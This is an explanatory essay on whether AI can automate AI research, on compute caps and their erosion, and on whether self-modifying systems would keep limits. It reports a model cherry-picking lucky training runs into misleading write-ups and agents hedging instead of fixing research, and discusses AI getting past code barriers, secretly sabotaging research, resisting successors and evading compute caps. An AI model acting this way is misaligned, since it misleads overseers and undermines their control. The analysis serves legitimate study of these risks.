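Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours to devise a new training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down, and at equal training times the figure was 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

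Both write-ups were misleading because the models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". TasteVal had found a milder form of the same weakness. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still did not match it, and neither did Fable 5 when given the paper. The models therefore had trouble making the right idea work, not only coming up with it.

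Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, which 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as final and settled for weak negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

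This suggests why a model can choose experiments well and still fail to invent a method. In TasteVal, a reliable score arrives soon after each experiment, and many of the worthwhile options are already in the literature, so a good researcher is one who ranks them well. A new method often performs badly at first, and the researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong or only needs a better version. If a good idea succeeds in only one of five quick tests, a researcher who drops every idea after one failure will discard 80 percent of the good ones. Even choosing experiments seems to get harder without a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

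The evidence on invention comes from only three research questions. The two authors who graded the papers for Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but nobody has yet run these tests on the best models of late 2026.

### Is the loop lossy?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, predicted results of this kind in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects by May 2026. He argues that runaway improvement needs a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than the last, without growing losses. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but with enough friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. AI is good at improving a single number, he writes, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Similar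 agents working in parallel also tend to produce similar ideas. Few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day, and companies would still argue about who gets the chips.

In reply to the first point, Anthropic argues that big ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, each researcher could direct far more of this work than before. Lambert also expects AI to automate engineering and basic model research, and doubts only that this will lead to the next big idea. Anthropic concedes some of the friction, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it and have more ideas than they can pursue.

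METR's result is awkward for Lambert because the pace rose more than some well-informed forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the result does not refute Lambert, because progress at a steady rate is still linear, even if that rate is twice the old one.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that better benchmark scores need not mean better research, because benchmarks consist of problems that a program can grade and developers now train models on exactly such problems. He also objects that the public has to take METR's 80 percent figure on trust. He argues that copies of one model lack the variety that recursive improvement needs, and he sees the rejected papers as an example of agents repeating themselves when left alone.

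His point about benchmarks is sound, and METR limits its own estimate to well-specified tasks for much the same reason. But he goes too far in presenting the 80 percent as help with writing code, because METR's guess covers AI assistance in general. TasteVal also weakens the suggestion that models have improved only at coding, although its tasks also have clear scores. Much of the work of building a model, such as making training run faster, has results that a program can check. Progress on that work could speed up the whole process even if models remained poor at open-ended research.

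### What compounding would look like

Even a large one-time increase in the pace of research can't establish that gains compound, because AI's help may stop growing afterwards. A steady pace wouldn't rule out compounding either, because if Cotra is right that discoveries get harder sooner when progress is faster, AI has to help more and more just to keep research at twice its old pace.

Evidence of compounding would be a pace that rose again with each of several generations of models, say from 2 to 3 to 4 times the old rate, while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. The rise would also have to hold on tasks the models had not nearly mastered, since Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation. A study, such as the randomized trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would then have to show that the better models caused the rise. METR has one rise, on one company's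 index, and a subjective estimate of its cause, which isn't enough to determine whether the reproduction number is above 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to calculate how close the loop might be. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI raises research productivity by about 9 percent per point on the capability index, short of the 15 percent needed for the loop, but they had not counted gains from choosing experiments better. On TasteVal, efficiency doubles with every 4.6 points, which adds about 15 percent per point to what a laboratory gets from its experimental computing. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, this gain would be enough across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the gain would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments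 took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as quickly in frontier research as it does on small tasks with fast, clear scores.

All these figures also come from companies that replace their AI assistants whenever they have better ones. A model with capped capabilities would give roughly the same help each year, so it would raise the pace of research only once, unless it got a better scaffold, more copies or a successor.

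## Would a limit on computing power hold capability down?

Running more copies of an AI system and training a better successor both take a lot of chips, and chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. Several proposals would therefore limit AI capability by capping computing power. Whether this works depends on how much capability a given amount of computation yields, and on how fast that changes.

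### Two proposals

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two limits on computing power. Any output of an AI model could use at most 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), counting both training and running the model, and each system could perform at most 10^20 FLOP per second. When Aguirre wrote, nobody had trained a model with as much as 10^27 FLOP, and roughly 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, could deliver 10^20 FLOP per second. The chips could enforce the limits themselves, for example by stopping after a set amount of computation unless a regulator renewed their license.

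The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, favors much tighter limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its main limits are these:

- No training run may use more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took.
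- Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from US and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.

Someone training in secret on sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

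The draft treaty also restricts research on better or much more efficient ways to train general AI systems, ways to train them on scattered chips, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on computation would fail without these restrictions because better algorithms would keep raising capability.

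### How better algorithms wear a limit away

Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year, so that reaching a given ability takes a third as much computation as the year before. A fixed amount of computation would then be equivalent to 81 times as much after four years and 1,000 times as much after 6.3 years. The two proposed limits, 10^24 and 10^27, differ by a factor of 1,000, so after 6.3 years developers who obeyed the lower limit could match what today's methods achieve at the higher one. If AI made algorithms improve four times as fast, they could do so in 1.6 years.

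Secret training gets easier at the same rate. Sixteen H100s now need two years to train a model at the 10^24 level. After four years of threefold annual gains, they could train an equally capable one in nine days.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared language models published between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* says the true figure might be tenfold or more, and warns that changing some doubtful statistical assumptions can shift an estimate by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, but it measures how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model's capability with less computing power.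 Some of that speed may come from learning from stronger models that already exist. A cap that kept anyone from training stronger models would eventually remove this help.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a fixed budget after four years | Time to a thousandfold gain | Same, if algorithms improve four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 times | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 81 times | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
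| 6-fold | about 1,300 times | 3.9 years | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 10,000 times | 3 years | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 13 million times | 1.7 years | 5 months |

Sixfold a year is probably the best figure for late 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite it as an estimate for modern models, whereas the threefold rate describes a period in which AI did almost none of the research. At the sixfold rate, a limit becomes a thousand times weaker in just under four years. The last column may then be too pessimistic, because the sixfold rate could already include some of AI's help with research.

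According to Epoch AI, most of this progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. A ban on algorithm research would not prevent those gains unless it also covered data. The draft treaty partly covers data, because its list of approved methods includes ways of selecting and generating it, but the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

Aguirre writes that better algorithms might force regulators to lower his limits, or might make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. A cap could even speed up work on better algorithms. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he expects companies that can't build bigger systems to spend their money on making smaller ones better. He means this as reassurance about the industry's future, but those improvements would also weaken the cap.

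### Do the gains depend on scale?

The table assumes that an improvement helps a small model as much as a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The threefold rate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, they replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older basic design, made a small model only about 8 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 22.

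They then trained models of several sizes with two designs: the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use, and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of computation for training a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale, but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

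Over 11 years, these totals amount to gains of 2.1-fold a year at the larger scale and 1.3-fold at the smaller one. Better algorithms would therefore have weakened a very low limit much more slowly than a high one. But a developer held to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the whole period would still have gained the full 2.1-fold a year, because the transformer works just as well at that scale whether or not anyone else trains bigger models. The finding is reassuring about small hidden clusters but much less so about the caps, because both proposals allow runs far larger than 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

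It also suggests that a limit would weaken unevenly. If two inventions supplied most of the gain, the limit might work well for years and then lose much of its effect at once.

Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on computation might slow discovery too. An invention that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large computers might pass over it. Gundlach's team extrapolated a very long way, though, since the largest model they trained had 29 million weights. They did not test changes in data, and they left out everything after 2023, including models that reason at length. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign that gains depended on scale, but it relied on statistics from published models, which are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

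To find out how much computation past discoveries took, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked up the original papers behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them needed almost no computation, typically because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. About half would have been possible for researchers with only eight H100 GPUs, or with only as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

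The transformer is on this list. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could repeat them in under an hour. So the invention that gained most from scale took little compute to find, and its advantage already showed in small experiments. At least in this case, that weakens the argument that a cap would keep researchers from finding such inventions.

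Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests at full scale, so they understate the computation needed. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. The computation behind a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and strict limits could then begin to slow discovery.

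*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) makes caps look more effective, because it attributes most progress at the frontier to computation. Training computation there grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms that all developers share added a factor of 7.5. A cap would remove that source of progress. But the paper also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. The least efficient developers could therefore gain a great deal under a cap by learning what their rivals already know.

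### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers can speed up the discovery of better algorithms only if they have enough computing power to test their ideas, or can manage with fewer tests. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labor, human or AI, and give them equal weight. Research effort is then

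F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, which makes F 1 as well, and K stays at 1 while L grows. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to F = 2/(1 + 1/L), which never exceeds 2, so unlimited AI researchers on fixed computing power could at most double the pace. If σ is 1, the pace is proportional to the square root of labor. If σ is 2, the formula reduces to F = (½ + ½√L)², and 100 times as much labor gives about 30 times the pace.

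| Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

The twofold ceiling at σ = 0.5 depends on giving computing power and labor equal weights. If computing power had a weight of a tenth, the ceiling would be tenfold. Even a twofold ceiling doesn't make a cap hold. If efficiency is tripling every year and research then doubles in speed, the thousandfold gain arrives after 3.1 years instead of 6.3. At σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in labor would produce that gain within three months, unless discoveries became much harder along the way.

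Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy much more computing per employee if it can easily substitute computing for labor, but not if it needs the two in fixed proportions. In the data, computing per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent that salaries rose relative to the price of computing, which gives a σ of 2.58, well into the range where labor can replace computing.

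Their second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its largest, and estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

The two versions give different results because the largest models kept growing. Suppose a company gets ten times as much computing power for research, but its largest model also needs ten times as much to train. Research input rises tenfold under the first version and stays the same under the second. Relative to salaries, computing became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

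The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that number is what the second version is about. The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results "qualitatively similar", but a value below 1 means there is a limit to what extra labor can achieve.

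If σ is below 1, a runaway on fixed computing power would require each discovery to make the next one easier, even if the research staff never grew. They find this implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on the returns to research.

A limit only on the size of training runs would relieve the shortage of computing power that, in the second version, might hold AI researchers back. A company with 10^26 FLOP a year for research can't run even one full-size experiment if its largest models take 10^27 FLOP, but it can run a hundred if the law limits every model to 10^24. To preserve the shortage, governments would also have to limit the total computing power used for experiments. The draft treaty instead requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, however many there are, and relies on its research ban.

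Later work has not settled the value of σ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reviews the evidence, finds it mixed, and concludes that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. There is now some direct evidence of substitution at small scale. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think more while choosing experiments, it got more out of the same experimental computing. In the most demanding setting, the model had to keep writing until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. It often predicted numerical results in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run early. The gain from more thinking is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, but the tasks were small and could be scored quickly, and nobody has repeated the test at the scale of a frontier model.

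### Computation after training

A capped model can close some of the gap with a stronger one without any new algorithm, by using more computation at run time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that laws such as the EU's AI Act, which singles out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, count only training computation. As a rule of thumb, he treats each tenfold increase in run-time computation as equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation per answer would perform like one trained with roughly 10^27, closing a thousandfold gap that better algorithms need years to close.

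The rule is rough. The studies behind it support anything from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28, and the benefit varies greatly between subjects. Ord also notes that many methods reach a plateau where more computation doesn't help, and that raising the plateau takes research. OpenAI had done some of that research by early 2025, when its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Someone who needs only a few important answers can afford that much extra computation long before people can afford it for everyday use.

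Aguirre does limit computation at run time, but his limits are too high to prevent this. By Ord's rough figures, a model at the level of GPT-4 needs about 10^12 operations per token, or 10^15 for an answer of a thousand tokens. Using ten thousand times as much computation on that answer would take 10^19 operations, a tenth of what Aguirre would allow a system to do every second. His limit would also permit about 100 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies that each write ten tokens a second. He intends it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and relies on legal liability and licensing for AI nearer the human level. But an organization of ten million copies is one way a system near human level might go far beyond it.

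A lower limit on the computing power used to run models would also become less effective over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the algorithms for running models become about three times as efficient every year, so the same amount of computing power would support more reasoning each year.

Repeated self-training can also make run-time gains permanent. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. After 40 days of self-play, its network played Go at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead, and far above any human when it did search. It is uncertain whether language models can improve as much this way. The draft treaty counts self-play as training, so its 10^23 limit on existing models would restrict the method. A rule that counted only the final training step would miss the computation used to produce the answers.

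Ord doubts that lawmakers can easily fix training thresholds, because a threshold that included run-time computation would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but aren't sufficient on their own.

### How long each limit would last

A fixed limit on the size of training runs would slow progress immediately. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly tenfold growth in effective compute into about 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms. Under the limit, hardware and spending could no longer make the largest runs bigger, but algorithms could still improve. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take 6.3 years instead of three, roughly half the speed. If algorithms improved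 sixfold a year, the same gain would take 3.9 years with the limit and 2.2 without it. If AI then quadrupled that faster pace, the gain would take about a year even with the limit. On tasks that benefit from longer thinking, part of the gain would be available immediately.

To keep capability from rising, regulators would have to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve. At a sixfold improvement each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall below 10^21 within four years. Sixteen H100s can do 10^21 FLOP in less than a day, so inspectors would have to find and watch much smaller clusters than the draft treaty covers. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that governing AI through computing power is probably no longer feasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

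A limit on the computation used to run a system can stop the system from improving itself if it leaves too little computation for research. The limit would have to be far below Aguirre's and apply to all copies combined. It would also rule out much of the useful work people want from bounded systems, and people with other tools could still improve the system.

The research ban is the only part of either proposal that addresses the cause of the erosion. If it worked, a limit on training could last for as long as governments upheld it. However, past discoveries often took few chips, and the ban has to cover research by AI as well as by people. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would need to control the running of models as well as their training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability.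 By October 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. A treaty that left today's models free to run would therefore let AI that can do much of the banned research keep running on permitted chips.

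## Would a self-modifying system keep its own limits?

Limits on chips come from outside a system, and they weaken as algorithms improve. A cap might last longer if the system itself kept to it. Its goals might give it a reason not to change, or it might rewrite its code only after proving that the new version respects the cap.

### Why most goals favor self-improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He explained the reasoning at a conference the following spring, using the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions make it most likely to win (*AGI-08 Talk*, posted in 2009). A better algorithm for choosing moves would help the robot in every later game, so by its own standard, improving the algorithm can be worth more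 than almost any move it could make in a single game. The same reasoning applies to any other goal that better planning would serve.

This reason is stronger when the system has more work ahead of it. Suppose the robot wins half its games, and could win 60 percent if it gave up 100 games to work on its software. With 10,000 games left, the work raises its expected wins from 5,000 to 5,940. With only 150 games left, it lowers them from 75 to 30. Systems that do short, bounded tasks, like the services Drexler describes, have much less to gain. With a few unusual goals, a system would do better to stay weak. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible.

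Omohundro thought that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was hopeless. If designers put barriers around a robot's code, the robot will treat getting past them as another problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing its own code, it can build a separate program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one. However, he was describing systems intelligent enough to find these solutions, and a cap is supposed to keep a system below that level, so his argument is stronger as a warning about what happens once a cap has failed.

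### Why a system might hold back

A rewrite can also damage a system's goals. Omohundro recognized this and expected systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most systems would find no way to make the change safe, and so would have good reason not to improve themselves. He thinks an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that people fear advanced AI. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it acts to avoid it.

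In his main example, an AI that makes paper clips considers building a more capable successor. If it tells the successor to collect steel, the successor may take apart the hardware the original runs on. Giving the successor the same reward doesn't solve the problem if the reward counts only the clips each system makes itself, because the two then compete for metal.

The original AI and its successor could instead share a single reward, but training may have taught the original to value something other than the reward. Suppose the original was rewarded for making paper clips, made them by bending metal, and came to value bending for its own sake. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a failure by the original's values. Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in a program they trained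 to open chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The original AI can't simply copy its learned goals into the successor either, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

Salib then asks in what order AI systems will acquire three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving themselves, and giving a successor the right goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI, and nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. If AI acquires the abilities in the same order, the first systems able to improve themselves will know that they can't do so safely. He therefore predicts that progress will stop at roughly the human level, "at least if the AIs have their way."

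This limit would hold without anyone enforcing it, but only until the system learned to pass on its goals reliably. Salib's argument would then no longer apply, and he expects the system would improve itself as far as it could.

### Improvements that create no rival

Salib's argument is strongest when the improvement is a newly trained successor. Faster hardware, more copies and better tools don't change the weights, so they are less likely to change a system's goals.

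Salib concedes that faster hardware is relatively safe for the system, but replies that getting it might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and that running at a very different speed could itself change a system's priorities. The first reply is weak because a system or its owner can rent faster chips. His answer about copies is better. If a system's goal is "maximize the metal that I bend," every copy is a competitor, and training tends to produce such goals because it rewards a system for what the system itself does. Large groups of identical agents can also behave in ways that none of them intends. But a system could give each copy one short task and delete the copy afterward, which leaves little time for rivalry. Tools are safer still, because a system can stop using a search engine or calculator that causes trouble.

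A system that feared a rival would therefore still have several ways past a cap. Gains from these safer methods might also help it solve the problem of goals, which would make the riskier changes safe.

Another objection is that a system may regard its successor as itself. Salib answers that identity doesn't matter, only whether the later system would serve the goals that the present one has when it decides. This is a good answer for a system with definite, long-term goals. But a system might count its successor's achievements as its own, whatever they were. It would then still have Omohundro's reason to improve itself, but not Salib's reason to hold back. A system that cared only about its current task would have little reason either to improve itself or to hold back.

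The most serious objection is that developers decide whether to improve AI. Salib accepts that people could push AI past the human level themselves, and he sees a serious danger that they might do it with narrow systems that have no awareness of their own situation. He suggests that more capable AIs might secretly sabotage such research by corrupting data or adding bugs. This would do little to reassure anyone who relies on a capability cap, because a system that could do this unnoticed has probably already exceeded the cap.

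So far, developers have been able to use models in their own development, as when OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its own training run. Salib's prediction could still hold, since it covers only human-level systems that can choose whether to improve themselves. But his argument currently offers little protection, because the models' owners make that choice.

### When goals survive a rewrite

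Omohundro and Salib assume that a system will try to protect its present goals. Mathematical models show when this is true. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a certain kind of ideal agent will never choose to change its utility function, the formula that scores how good each outcome is. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that this result holds only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

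Suppose the chess robot could change its goal from winning to losing. If it judges this change by its current goal, it refuses, because it would win fewer games. If it judges by the goal it would have afterward, it may accept, because losing is easier. If it can't foresee what a change to its code will do, it may change its goal by accident.

Even an agent that meets both conditions may have a reason to change its goals. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows this to its rivals. This makes its threat of retaliation believable, which may deter them from attacking.

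These theorems apply to a system's goals, not to limits on its abilities. The robot can keep its goal of winning through a thousand upgrades that each make it more capable. The theorems would apply to a limit only if it were part of the goal, as in "win without using more than this much computing power." The wording would also have to cover any helpers and successors the robot might build, or the robot could use them to get around the limit.

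The models are also highly idealized, because their agents already choose the best action available to them and so can't get better at reasoning. A real system would have to judge changes whose effects it couldn't fully predict, and one way to do that is to require a proof.

### A machine that waits for proof

The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), rewrites any part of its code only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the available information about its environment, and its utility function. The second program searches for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give higher expected utility than leaving the current code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code.

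The machine switches to a new program only after proving that switching now is better than keeping the current one and continuing to search, since the search might find a larger gain. It therefore doesn't simply take the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal," provided that the axioms are consistent.

In practice, the search could take too long to be practical. It tries every method of finding proofs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the method's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a method 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^20. A method that would take one second if run alone might need 10^20 seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe. The machine could speed up the search by rewriting it, but it would first have to find a proof that the faster version was worthwhile.

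A Gödel machine must also reject every improvement it can't prove useful, even those that would help. This slows the machine down but doesn't cap its ability. If its utility function doesn't include a limit, it can accept any provable gain in ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids both problems by testing changes instead of proving them useful, but it loses the guarantee that proof provides.

### Trusting an equal

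Relying on proof causes a deeper problem when a system is designing another system like itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, within a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but finds proofs faster. The agent can't check every action in advance, so it reasons in general terms:

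1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code, but it generally can't prove the second. Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T can already prove S. To trust the successor's proof that an action is safe, the agent would therefore have to prove for itself that the action is safe, which is the work it was trying to delegate. Adding the second step to T as an axiom doesn't help, because T then becomes inconsistent and can prove anything, including that a terrible action is safe.

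An agent that trusts its future self too much can also fail in a simpler way. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that waiting is fine because its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument for waiting longer. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that can't trust its future self presses it immediately.

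One partial solution is a sequence of theories in which an agent using one theory can trust only proofs from the theory just below it. An agent that starts with the seventh theory above the base can build a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it reaches the base and can't justify another. A better solution uses an endless sequence in which an agent using any theory can trust proofs from the next, but only proofs of statements of the form "at every time step, this condition holds," where a computer can check the condition for any given step. An agent can then justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

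Some caps have this form. For example, a computer can check whether a system has used more than its allotted computing power by any given step, so an agent could in principle keep such a limit through endless rewrites.

In later work, *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that weigh probabilities instead of relying on proofs, and to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. They prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the world rewards only what it does and not how it thinks. But such an agent never has to trust a later self it can't predict. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they need a further assumption, roughly that the agent believes its own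 decisions are good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable," and describe all their results as sketches.

Their theorems rule out only a strict preference for change. If removing a cap made no difference to an agent's goals, the agent would have no reason to either remove or keep it.

Yampolskiy counts Löb's theorem and the button problem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, but they stop only systems that insist on this kind of assurance. The Löbian obstacle makes a careful design harder to build, but it doesn't hold back a company that trains a successor and tests it, or an agent that keeps any change that raises its score.

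A designer could avoid much of the problem by keeping the proof checker fixed while everything else changes. In a comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, one reader suggests that such a "fixed meta level" might make it easier to show that a very powerful AI will have some desirable property.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

By Rice's theorem, even a fixed checker cannot decide for every program whether that program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "danger." For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden, then prints "danger" if Q finishes. We could then find out whether Q ever finishes by checking the new program, but Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

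The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts to a million and then stops will stop. Yampolskiy notes that the theorem is a problem for a system that searches through arbitrary code, but that people can avoid it by designing programs for a purpose. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine handles only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

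A checker also doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program, because it can accept only the changes that come with a valid proof that they follow its rules. It will reject some harmless changes, but if the checker and its rules are correct, it will never accept one that breaks the rules.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small working example. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A proof checker called Lean then admits or rejects the change. One proposal let a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that "2 3 4" would give 24. Lean admitted it because a proof showed that everything that had worked before, such as 1 + 2 = 3, would still work the same way. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, for which no such proof exists. The system can also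 change the rules for admission, but only if a second checker one level up approves.

The example shows that a self-modifying system can provably keep a chosen property. But the property here is that old behavior stays the same, which allows any amount of new behavior. A cap would have to exclude certain new abilities.

### Growth that spoils learning

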